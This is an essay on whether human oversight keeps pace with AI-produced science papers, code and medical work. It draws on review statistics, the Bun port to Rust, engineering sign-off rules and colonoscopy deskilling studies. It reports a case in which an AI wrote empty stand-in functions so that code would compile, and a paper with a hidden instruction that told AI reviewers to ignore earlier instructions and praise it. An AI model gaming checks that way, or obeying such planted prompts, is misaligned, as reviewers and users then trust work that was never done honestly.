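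Unreliable review becomes more of a problem when papers are easy to produce. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a person who submits one will probably fail. A company that submits 20 such papers has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted, if the decisions are independent (1 − 0.9²⁰). It can then announce the success without mentioning the failures. In one disclosed test, developers submitted three AI-generated manuscripts to a 2025 conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

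Some reviewers now give papers to AI systems, and some authors try to exploit this. Nick Brown, who investigates flawed research, found an instruction in tiny, camouflaged type inside a figure in one paper. It told any AI reviewer to ignore its earlier instructions and give the paper a good review. A journal published the paper, and the publisher has since retracted it. Retraction Watch (2026) reported in July that hidden prompts had also exposed AI-written reviews at a conference.

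Even simple checks are failing more often. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to work that doesn't exist. About one in 2,828 papers had at least one such reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The share is still small, but authors and journals are missing errors that software could find by looking up each title, which takes seconds. In one case, the editors of an education journal could not explain how fake references had got into an editorial they had written.

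### Moving up or becoming the bottleneck

AI may let scientists spend less time on proofs and programming and more on choosing questions and judging which answers matter. Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, said the day of OpenAI's release began "a new era" for his field. But at a meeting in OpenAI's offices in August 2026, Daniel Litt, of the University of Toronto, warned of a possible future with no high-quality mathematics research, in which "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In a less extreme version of that future, mathematicians would keep their expertise but spend their careers with a growing backlog of unread proofs, or put their names to results they had not checked.

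Which of these happens in a field depends largely on how much it costs to verify a result there.

| Type of work | What a program can check | What people still have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | Every step of the proof | What the theorem says, and whether it is new and important |
| Mathematics in ordinary prose | Some errors, using AI reviewers | The whole argument |
| Machine learning with a fixed target | The score | Whether the score measures something useful |
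| Open-ended machine learning research | Whether the code runs and gives the same numbers | The choice of data and experiments, and the conclusions |
| Molecular biology | Whether a pattern is in the data | What it does, by experiment |

The optimistic view best fits formal mathematics and machine learning with a fixed target, where experts can reject most bad results without reading them and so have time to consider the good ones. Even so, hundreds of correct theorems are hard to absorb if the papers explaining them are unreadable. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, told a meeting at the Royal Society that AI companies are doing only one part of the job.

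In the other three kinds of work, experts are more likely to become the bottleneck, because they still have to do most of the checking. If nobody limits how many projects AI systems submit, the projects that experts have no time to assess will go unread or pass with a superficial review. An AI company that publishes in bulk could reduce the burden by paying for independent checks, or by releasing results only as fast as experts can assess them.

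A field can also move from one group to the other. OpenAI says it will add formal proofs to its release as it obtains them, and each one saves referees from checking the steps themselves. Biology will probably change more slowly. Human scientists still carry out all of Anthropic's laboratory experiments, though the company is studying whether AI could run laboratory robots with little human involvement. Robots might make experiments cheaper, but they wouldn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for two years.

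## Engineering: review and sign-off when machines do the work

Software companies usually have a second programmer review each change before it goes into the shared code. The author submits the change as a *pull request*, a colleague comments on it or approves it, and someone then merges it. Because the review software records every step, companies have unusually good data on how human review changes when AI increases the volume of work.

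### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. AI probably did not cause all of this increase. The researchers' main estimate, which allows for changes that affected the whole company, is that AI multiplied the number by 1.46.

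The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The table applies these shares to 1,000 pull requests before the change and the corresponding 3,100 after it, with rounded figures.

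| What human reviewers did | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commented | 390 | 650 |
| Approved without comment | 500 | 1,500 |
| Nothing | 110 | 990 |

Human reviewers commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. Approvals without comments are hard to interpret, because a reviewer who reads carefully and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who doesn't read at all.

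The usual measures of quality hardly moved. Developers still merged most pull requests (85%, down from 91%), and the share of reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. According to He and colleagues, this is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out a slower one.

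A merge rate is a weak measure of quality if reviewers have become more lenient, because they would also merge bad code. The revert share can be misleading too. At the usage levels of April 2026, reverts per developer were about 1.4 times as high as before, while total changes per developer were about 1.8 times as high. The share of reverts therefore fell while their number rose, and users are affected by the number of faults. Programmers also often fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. A security hole may go unnoticed for a year, and code that is hard to understand may cause trouble only when someone has to modify it.

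This company was keen on AI and did not limit spending on it, so other companies may differ. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, reports that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for both AI-written and other code. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, 79% of the merged changes that people made with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of five AI agents drew more comments than changes made by humans.

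These findings are compatible. He and colleagues also found that AI-written changes got about 9% more human comments than similar-sized changes by the same author in the same month, so reviewers don't seem to trust AI-written code more. They have less attention to spare for each change, whether a person or AI wrote it.

### Why more code has not meant many more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Autocomplete tools raised the number of *commits*, the individual changes that developers save, by 40%. The cumulative increase reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones. But according to MIT Sloan's summary of the paper, projects increased by only 50% and releases by 30%. The researchers also found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces,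 but no increase in total use.

Before anyone can use a program, someone has to decide what to build, write the code, check that the parts work together, try it with customers, and judge whether it is ready. If AI speeds up only the writing, unfinished work accumulates at the other steps. Demirer and colleagues express this as an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value this low means that more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

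A simple formula from economics shows how strong this limit can be. Let *A* be the amount of coding and *H* the amount of human work on the other steps, both equal to 1 before AI. An elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. With weights chosen to match the 30% figure, output is:

(0.57 × A⁻³ + 0.43 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If coding rises by 180%, *A* is 2.8 and output is about 1.30. Unlimited coding would raise output only to about 1.32. Doubling the human work while *A* stays at 2.8 would raise output to about 2.3. On these assumptions, a company that already has AI agents would gain far more from faster review and testing than from a better code generator.

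Release counts may understate the benefit, because a release with twice as many improvements still counts as one. Some developers may also use AI for experiments they never meant to release. The flat total for app use is harder to explain this way, but users have limited time, so new apps may replace old ones.

### Moving Bun to another language in 11 days

Programmers who want to rely less on human review need other ways to find mistakes. The port of Bun, a popular tool for running and building JavaScript programs, had several. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May. He estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.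 Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in presenting the project as a success.

The port added about a million lines. At a hypothetical 300 lines an hour, one person would need almost two years of full-time work to read them. Sumner himself compared much of the new code with the old, but he relied mainly on other checks.

He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, and tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. One wrote a piece of code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a fourth made the corrections. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, which Claude also fixed.

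When a mistake kept happening, Sumner changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, Claude made some code compile by replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify, and the problem stopped within hours.

The strongest check was Bun's existing test suite. The tests are in TypeScript, a third language, so the team could run the same ones on the old program and the new. On Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million separate checks. The new version passed on every platform before Sumner merged it. He confirmed that the tests had run, and said nobody had skipped or deleted any to get this result.

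The new code reached users in stages after the merge. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, began using the new Bun on 17 June, and Simon Willison, an independent programmer, found signs of it in his own copy (Willison, 2026). Prisma (2026), a database company, tried a test version and reported that it handled memory and connection problems that had affected the old one. The stable version, which also included many new features, came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge.

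#### What the tests missed

By early July Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, all of which the team had fixed. One came from a line of Zig that checked a condition and also did necessary work. Rust omits the equivalent check when the program is built for release, so the work was omitted too. The debugging version worked correctly, so tests on that version alone could not have found the fault.

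Another fault came from a temporary number that Claude had left in the code. It cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, too few for some real projects. Reaching the new limit also exposed an old mistake that Claude had copied from the Zig code. Comparing a new program with an old one can't reveal a mistake they share unless it affects the two programs differently.

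A formal proof covers every case its theorem describes, not just the cases someone thought to test. The AI reviewers could find other problems, but they were copies of the model that wrote the code, so they may have shared some of its blind spots.

#### Since the release

The Bun team said in *Bun 1.4* (2026) that the first stable Rust version fixed over 2,900 issues. An October update, *Bun v1.4.3* (2026), fixed another 166. Neither number shows how many faults came from the port to Rust, since large projects fix bugs all the time.

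Some users are unhappy with how the project now works. Just before the August release, Piirainen complained in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* about missed dates and more than 5,000 open pull requests. He counted 15,800 commits in a month from Bun's automated account and 790 from Sumner. To read all the automated commits in a 160-hour working month, one person would have to read about 99 an hour.

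Other programmers have continued the old Zig version in two projects. The founder of one, Buz, opposes AI but plans to use it temporarily to clean up the code, some of which AI had written before the port. According to OpenNET's *Представлены Buz и Cruller*, he thinks sorting out about 600,000 lines by hand is unrealistic. His problem shows how hard it is to return to human review once a project has a lot of code that nobody understands well.

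### What AI developers report about themselves

A port is easier to check than most engineering because the old program shows what the new one should do. AI companies' figures cover a wider range of tasks, but the companies are measuring their own work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures.

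OpenAI reported that more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). This figure is more believable because it is less flattering to OpenAI. It also counts only successes, some of which may have depended on human help. Suppose 60 of 100 tasks succeed, 33 of them with human intervention. If those 33 would otherwise have failed, the agents alone would have completed only 27. Removing people would then require a way to recognise when a task is going wrong.

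### Responsible charge

Engineers who design bridges and buildings work under stricter rules than programmers. A licensed engineer puts a personal seal on the plans to certify that he or she was in *responsible charge* of the work. The engineer must have directed the design and be able to defend it, even if other people did most of the calculations.

North Carolina's version of the rule, reproduced in the state transport department's ethics training (NCDOT, 2026), requires the engineer to have direct control over the work and full professional knowledge of it. The engineer must know the work's purpose and limitations, be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions, and have authority to change or reject the work while it is in progress. An engineer can meet these duties while assistants do the arithmetic, without repeating every calculation, but not by sealing a stranger's finished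 design after a quick look.

Licensing boards have mostly applied this old rule to AI instead of writing a new one. The North Carolina board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require an engineer who uses AI to keep responsible charge "over all aspects of the work". In January 2026 Idaho's board sent its licensees *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*, a position statement from NCEES, the national council of licensing boards. The board noted that Idaho had not adopted the statement into law. PEGNL, which regulates engineers in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, supports "confident" as well as responsible use in its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026).

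The industry takes a similar position. The research institute of the American Council of Engineering Companies published *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) in August, after it consulted engineering firms, insurers, lawyers and people involved in licensing. According to HPAC Engineering's *ACEC Research* (2026), the study holds that engineers remain responsible for the quality of their work whether or not they use AI. This principle does not specify how much checking is enough.

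### A thousand versions of one beam

Suppose an engineer needs a steel beam to support a library floor. AI software produces 1,000 designs with different shapes and grades of steel, calculates the strength of each, and recommends the lightest one that is strong enough. At half an hour each, checking them all would take 500 hours. But the engineer will seal only one, so responsible charge probably doesn't require reading the other 999.

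Checking a random sample of the designs would be a mistake. Suppose the software wrongly passes five weak beams out of 1,000 designs. A random sample of 50 has about a 77% chance of including none of them (0.95⁵). But weak beams are often lighter, so software that searches for the lightest design may well recommend one of the five. The engineer should therefore check the recommended beam in full, preferably with a method that doesn't depend on the same software.

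A calculation can be done perfectly but start from the wrong load. American standards assume a load of about 2.4 kilonewtons per square metre for people and furniture in an office, and about 7.2 for library book stacks. If the beams are 3 metres apart, each metre of beam carries 7.2 kilonewtons in the office and 21.6 in the book stacks. The greatest bending moment in a simple beam is wL²/8, where *w* is the load per metre and *L* is the length. An 8-metre beam therefore has a greatest bending moment of 57.6 kilonewton-metres in the office and 172.8 in the book stacks.

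If the software assumed the room was an office, all 1,000 designs would allow for only a third of the bending that the books and people cause. An engineer could recheck every line of arithmetic and still miss this correlated error, but would catch it at once by asking what the room was for. North Carolina's requirement to know the purpose of the work is well suited to catching it.

The rule is harder to satisfy if a client plans to build all 1,000 designs, for example as road sign supports at 1,000 sites. The engineer might set limits on height, wind and soil, test the program at the extremes of those limits, and have separate software check every design. They could then explain why each support is safe without reading every calculation. But if the program produces a different kind of support for each site, testing a few shows little about the others, and the engineer would have to examine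 each one or refuse to seal it.

### When an engineer can sign for unread work

Signing for unread work is most defensible when the engineer can check it against a reliable standard that the AI did not produce. Sumner had the old program and its tests. The structural engineer has the building code and a separate calculation. A team adding a new feature may have no such standard. If the same AI writes both the feature and its tests, the same misunderstanding of what the customer wanted can get into both, and every test will pass. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the extra work leaned towards new features and bug fixes, so many of the changes probably had no old version to check against.

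The checks also have to resemble real use. Bun's million or so checks did not include a project with enough long file names, and more tests on small projects would not have found that fault. Engineers who rely on tests need to know roughly what the tests leave out, and to read more of the code where a failure would do the most harm, such as code that handles passwords.

Someone also has to understand the system well enough to investigate when a check fails. Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself, and the Rust code kept the structure of the Zig code, so he knew what the new code was supposed to do. An engineer who never knew the old system couldn't safely copy his method. Programmers may also lose this understanding as AI writes more of the code.

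Finally, the engineer needs a chance to correct mistakes before they do serious harm. Bun's team could release a faulty version to a few users, then fix it and release another. This works less well for software that could leak private data, because nobody can undo a leak. A structural engineer can test a sample beam to destruction, but can't show that a library is safe by opening it with a few books and readers, because the floor may hold until the shelves are full.

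## Whether experts keep the skills that oversight requires

A physician is unlikely to catch an AI system's mistake unless she could have made much of the decision without it. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reported a survey in June 2026 in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

AI could undermine experts' skills in three ways. An experienced physician may lose a skill, which is *deskilling* in the strict sense. A trainee may never acquire the skill because AI did that part of the work from the start. A trainee may also learn mistakes from the AI. For example, if the software keeps marking harmless folds of the bowel as growths, she may start to see growths there herself. Refresher practice can restore a faded skill, but a trainee who never had it needs full training, and someone with a wrong habit needs correction.

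The best evidence about experienced clinicians comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI software marks anything in the video that looks like a growth, and the doctor does everything else.

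### The Polish colonoscopy study

Four Polish centres introduced such software at the end of 2021 as part of a larger trial. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked at 1,443 examinations done without AI, comparing those from the three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

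| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Doctor found an adenoma or cancer | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

The doctors' detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At their earlier rate, they would have found growths in about 39 more of the 648 patients. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, but they were so rare that the study could have missed a fairly large decline.

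Because the study is a before-and-after comparison, anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the fall in adenoma detection. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and the extra patients may have had fewer adenomas.

The later patients were also younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62. Age alone probably doesn't explain the fall. Doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points to cause it. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI was introduced. But they could adjust only for what was in the records, which didn't give the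 reason for the examination for 37% of patients and had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

Chance may have played a part too. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start, 29% and 40%, had the largest falls. Centres that do unusually well for three months tend to do less well in the next three, whatever software they use.

The last column of the table gives a further reason for doubt. It shows that the Polish doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than they had before it arrived, whereas a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. One explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered both of the later figures. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that if working with AI makes doctors worse without it, the doctors in the trials' comparison groups may have been worse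 than usual, which would have made AI look more helpful than it was. The Polish data can't show which explanation is right.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. A doctor with 28 years' experience is unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like, especially when she still does nearly half her examinations without AI. She may instead be looking less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues also think reduced motivation and focus are likely, and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI. Doctors can probably regain their attention faster than they can relearn a forgotten skill.

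### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics from 2021 to 2025. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies before using AI, 100 with it, and 100 after the researchers removed it. Before the trial, six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

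The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. A polyp is any growth on the bowel lining, whether or not it is an adenoma. This measure needs no laboratory analysis, but the doctor has to estimate the polyp's size by eye, and researchers have validated the measure less thoroughly than the adenoma detection rate.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
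|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% of 1,075 | 26.7% of 1,088 | 27.2% of 1,045 |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% of 678 | 39.5% of 651 | 36.3% of 476 |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Afterwards, they found no more than they had at the start, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients. Without that adjustment, part of the gain appeared to remain, but their last group of patients was older and included fewer people with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom doctors found fewer polyps. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly in any phase.

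Pedersen and colleagues planned the trial to detect a rise from 30% to 35% while doctors were using AI. With about 5,000 examinations, it had an 87% chance of detecting that rise. For the experienced doctors, it would probably also have detected a lasting fall as large as the Polish one. It could easily have missed a smaller fall, since the results fit anything from a drop of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2. The evidence on the less experienced doctors is weaker, because three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase.

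### Whether the two studies conflict

The results conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors still used AI on some days and worked without it on others, while the Norwegian doctors no longer had it at all. A doctor who pays less attention because the AI will soon be available again may concentrate again once it is removed. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the Polish effect may be real but temporary.

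The studies also measured different things. In one of the colonoscopy trials that Sánchez reviews, much of AI's benefit was in finding adenomas of 5 millimetres or less. If doctors became worse at finding these, the Polish measure could show it, but the Norwegian one would largely miss it. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the software, perhaps because some ignored it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

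Chance could explain much of the remaining difference. The Polish results fit a reduction of 11% to 47% in the odds of finding an adenoma. The results for the experienced Norwegian doctors fit anything from a 24% reduction in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% increase. A true reduction of 11% to 24% would fit both.

Neither study covers a doctor who has used AI for a decade. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, and an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss caused by AI. Scientific American describes accountants who lost access to an automated system after using it for more than ten years and found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system was not AI, but the case shows that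 professionals can lose skills if they stop practising for long enough.

### Randomised experiments outside medicine

Researchers can avoid the problem of changing patients by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI and giving everyone the same test afterwards. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension, with 1,222 participants recruited online. Some participants practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar and the others without it. GPT-5 already had the solution to each fraction problem, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

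| Experiment (people analysed) | Solved, practised with AI | Solved, practised without AI | Skipped, practised with AI | Skipped, practised without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first (305) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could pass with GPT-5's help. The exclusions removed 3% of the AI group and 26% of the other group, so more of the weaker participants remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before practice began. The gap in correct answers was 6 percentage points, compared with 17 in the first experiment, and the difference in skipped problems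 could have been due to chance.

How people used the AI may matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they mainly asked for answers, and these participants later solved 65% of the problems without help. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who had practised without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, though, so those less interested in the task may have been more likely to ask for answers.

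Scientific American describes an experiment by researchers at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools. In it, 52 software engineers had to complete a coding task with a library that was new to them, and half had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which names the researchers as Shen and Tamkin, the AI group was not significantly faster, and the engineers who delegated the work to AI had the lowest scores. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer needs to review AI's work.

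These experiments don't show that professionals lose established skills. Adults don't forget how to do fractions in fifteen minutes, so it is more likely that those who did worse made less effort or had less practice than the other group. Participants also earned the same amount however many problems they solved and could skip one by clicking a button, while a physician has strong reasons not to give up on a patient. The engineers' experiment is more relevant to training because it measured what people learned about something new. But it tested them only once, soon after the task, and a junior programmer who learns little at first may catch up within a month.

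Software designed for teaching might do less harm. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which practice with GPT-4 worsened high school students' later results in mathematics, but a version designed as a tutor did less damage. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), researchers compared two chatbots with a teaching system that has learners write, run and correct code themselves. The system's users improved the most, but this is weak evidence for any particular design because the study had only 54 learners and the researchers were testing their own product.

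### Where juniors would learn

In colonoscopy, trainees still do every examination, even when software marks the growths. Training juniors is harder when AI takes over whole cases, as with prescription renewals in Utah. Juniors usually learn on routine cases because these are common and fairly safe.

Suppose a junior physician must decide 1,000 cases before she can handle difficult ones alone, and her clinic sees 2,000 suitable cases a year. She can finish in six months. If AI decides 80% of the cases, she needs two and a half years, and most of the cases left for her are the difficult ones she isn't ready for. The clinic could give her some cases that AI would otherwise decide, but those decisions would be slower and possibly worse. The clinic also might not benefit from training her, since another clinic can hire her afterward.

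Training with AI may nevertheless help when the trainee still does the work. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three new doctors in Poland who had trained with AI with three who had not. Each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. In their first 1,000 examinations without AI, the doctors who had trained with it found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the other three in 30.3%. The researchers suggest that the doctors trained with AI learned to inspect the bowel more thoroughly because of the frequent alerts during training.

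The study included 6,000 patients but only six doctors, and detection rates vary a lot between doctors. Among the seven less experienced doctors in Norway, rates ranged from 22% to 46% before they had used AI. Two groups of three doctors could easily differ by five percentage points even if AI training had no effect.

The same study is mildly reassuring about the worry that trainees will pick up the AI's weaknesses. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, gastroenterologists at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, fear that trainees will look for the software's marks instead of for growths, and so miss the flat growths, called sessile serrated lesions, that AI is worse at finding. But the Polish doctors who had trained with AI found these lesions in 12.5% of patients, compared with 7.1% for the other doctors. The same reservation about six doctors applies here.

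Levartovsky and Kopylov also point to an experiment in which doctors using AI more often mistook normal bowel lining for growths. Like the experiments in which physicians accepted wrong advice, it shows that AI can mislead people while they use it. To find out whether people keep making the same mistake without AI, researchers would have to train them with software that makes a known error and then test them without the software.

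### Practising without the machine

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues propose, in a letter about the Polish study (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025), that hospitals schedule regular practice with AI switched off, either in routine work or on a simulator. Levartovsky and Kopylov want similar sessions for trainees, along with formal tests of competence and teaching on the growths that AI tends to miss. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, which warned about deskilling in 2019, has published a curriculum on using AI safely and effectively. Mori told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

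The Polish study gives reason to doubt that AI-free days are enough to preserve doctors' skills. After the software arrived, the doctors did 47% of their examinations without it, far more unaided practice than most hospitals would schedule. If AI did make them worse, that much practice did not prevent it. The Norwegian result suggests that a longer break might work better, but it can't show this, because those doctors may never have got worse.

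Practice without AI also puts patients at risk. If AI raises detection by 8 percentage points, as the randomised trials suggest, about eight in every 100 patients examined without it will leave with adenomas that AI would have helped to find. The number is lower if those trials exaggerate the benefit. Simulators and recorded examinations avoid this risk, but doctors may concentrate harder in a session they know is a test than at the end of a long clinic.

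Another proposal is that clinicians should judge each case themselves before they see the AI's answer. Sánchez treats this as an idea that still needs testing. Answering first gives clinicians practice in every case, and the immediate loss of accuracy may be small, as it was in the trial by Everett and colleagues. But that trial did not measure whether answering first preserves skill. It also takes much of the time that AI is supposed to save, so a busy clinic might ask for it in only one case in ten.

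Hospitals also need a way to notice when skills are slipping. Van de Sande and colleagues want them to audit performance with and without AI separately. This is difficult to do for an individual doctor because it takes so many procedures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies from before AI was introduced and another 820 from afterwards. None of the Norwegian doctors did more than 325 in any phase. A hospital would have to combine the results of many doctors, or test each doctor on recordings in which it already knows where the growths are.

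### Skills that may safely lapse

Van de Sande and colleagues argue that some loss of skill is harmless. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to something else, as they did with calculators. An endoscopist who relies on AI to spot growths might spend more time checking that the camera has seen the whole bowel. They consider the loss unsafe only when a hospital fails to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent, working badly or misleading.

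A skill can probably lapse if people don't need it to catch the machine's errors or to keep working when the machine is down.

| Skill | Needed to catch errors? | Needed when the AI is down? |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting growths during a colonoscopy | Yes, because the software misses some | Yes, for examinations that can't wait |
| Moving the camera so that it sees the whole bowel | Yes, because the software can't mark what the camera hasn't seen | Yes |
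| Recognising that a patient's drug has become unsafe | Yes | Yes |
| Grading retinal photographs, for primary care staff | No, if eye specialists check a sample | No, if screening can wait |

The last row shows that it often matters how many people need a skill, as well as whether anyone does. Primary care staff can use eye-screening software without being able to grade its images, because they never did that work. But someone has to grade the sample, so a health system still needs enough eye specialists with regular practice. If experts supervise whole systems, fewer of them may need to keep a skill, but those who do will need to be very good at it.

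An academic quoted by Science Media Centre imagined one side of the debate asking "who cares if more cancer is identified" and the other worrying about the correlated errors of an unsupervised AI. Which concern matters more depends partly on whether people can catch those errors. If even fully skilled reviewers would make the AI's decisions worse on average, keeping them in practice as reviewers wastes effort. Emanuel and his coauthors expect physicians' loss of skill to strengthen this argument, but the colonoscopy studies only weakly support that prediction.

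Even as AI gets better, some experts will still need to be able to work without it during an outage. A hospital that loses its systems for a day can postpone most screening, but not the diagnosis of a patient with chest pain. The hospital could run occasional drills in which emergency staff diagnose simulated patients without AI, to see which tasks they can no longer do well enough. The drills would have to include doctors who trained after AI arrived, because older colleagues may still rely on what they learned before it.

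## Who answers for a harmful decision

Even a skilled reviewer will miss some of an AI system's errors, and an injured patient may then ask who is responsible. Responsibility can mean three things here. *Blame* is a moral judgement that someone acted badly. *Legal liability* is an obligation to pay compensation or accept a penalty. The *duty to explain and repair* requires someone to tell the patient what happened, treat the injury and prevent it from happening to others.

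Moral blame, legal liability and the ability to explain a failure can lie with different people or organisations. A hospital may have to pay for an employee's mistake even though its managers did nothing wrong. A software company may be the only party that can explain a failure, yet legally owe the patient nothing. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) describes two conditions that many philosophers set for moral blame: the person controlled the action, and they understood it and its likely consequences well enough. Someone who lacked control or knowledge has an excuse, unless their own recklessness or negligence caused the lack.

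### One missed bleed and four parties

Suppose a man hits his head in a fall, and a hospital scans his brain. AI software reports no bleeding. A radiologist with a long queue looks at the scan and agrees, and the hospital sends him home. But he has a small bleed, which leaves him with permanent brain damage. Later the hospital discovers that the software often misses small bleeds on images from the older type of scanner that the hospital uses.

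| Party | What it controlled | What might have prevented the injury |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Her reading of this scan | Looking longer, or asking a colleague |
| Hospital | The choice of software and scanner, and her workload | Testing the software on its own old scans, or giving her more time |
| Developer | The training data, the tests and the warnings | Testing on older scanners, or telling hospitals that it had not |
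| Regulator | The conditions of sale | Requiring separate results for each type of scanner |

The radiologist had the last chance to prevent the injury, but she had the least control of anyone involved. If nobody had told her about the problem with older scanners, she would not have known that this scan needed a closer look. She is still partly to blame if a careful radiologist would have seen the bleed. Price argues that giving the physician final responsibility "poorly reflects the reality of modern medical technology and practice". This case supports that argument because three other parties could have acted months earlier.

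The radiologist also cannot explain and repair the harm alone. She can tell the patient what she saw, but the developer has to find out why the software missed the bleed. The hospital has to recheck the scans of other patients the software cleared, because the same error may have affected them. A successful lawsuit against the radiologist would compensate this man but would not bring any of those patients back to the hospital.

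### Why patients sue the doctor

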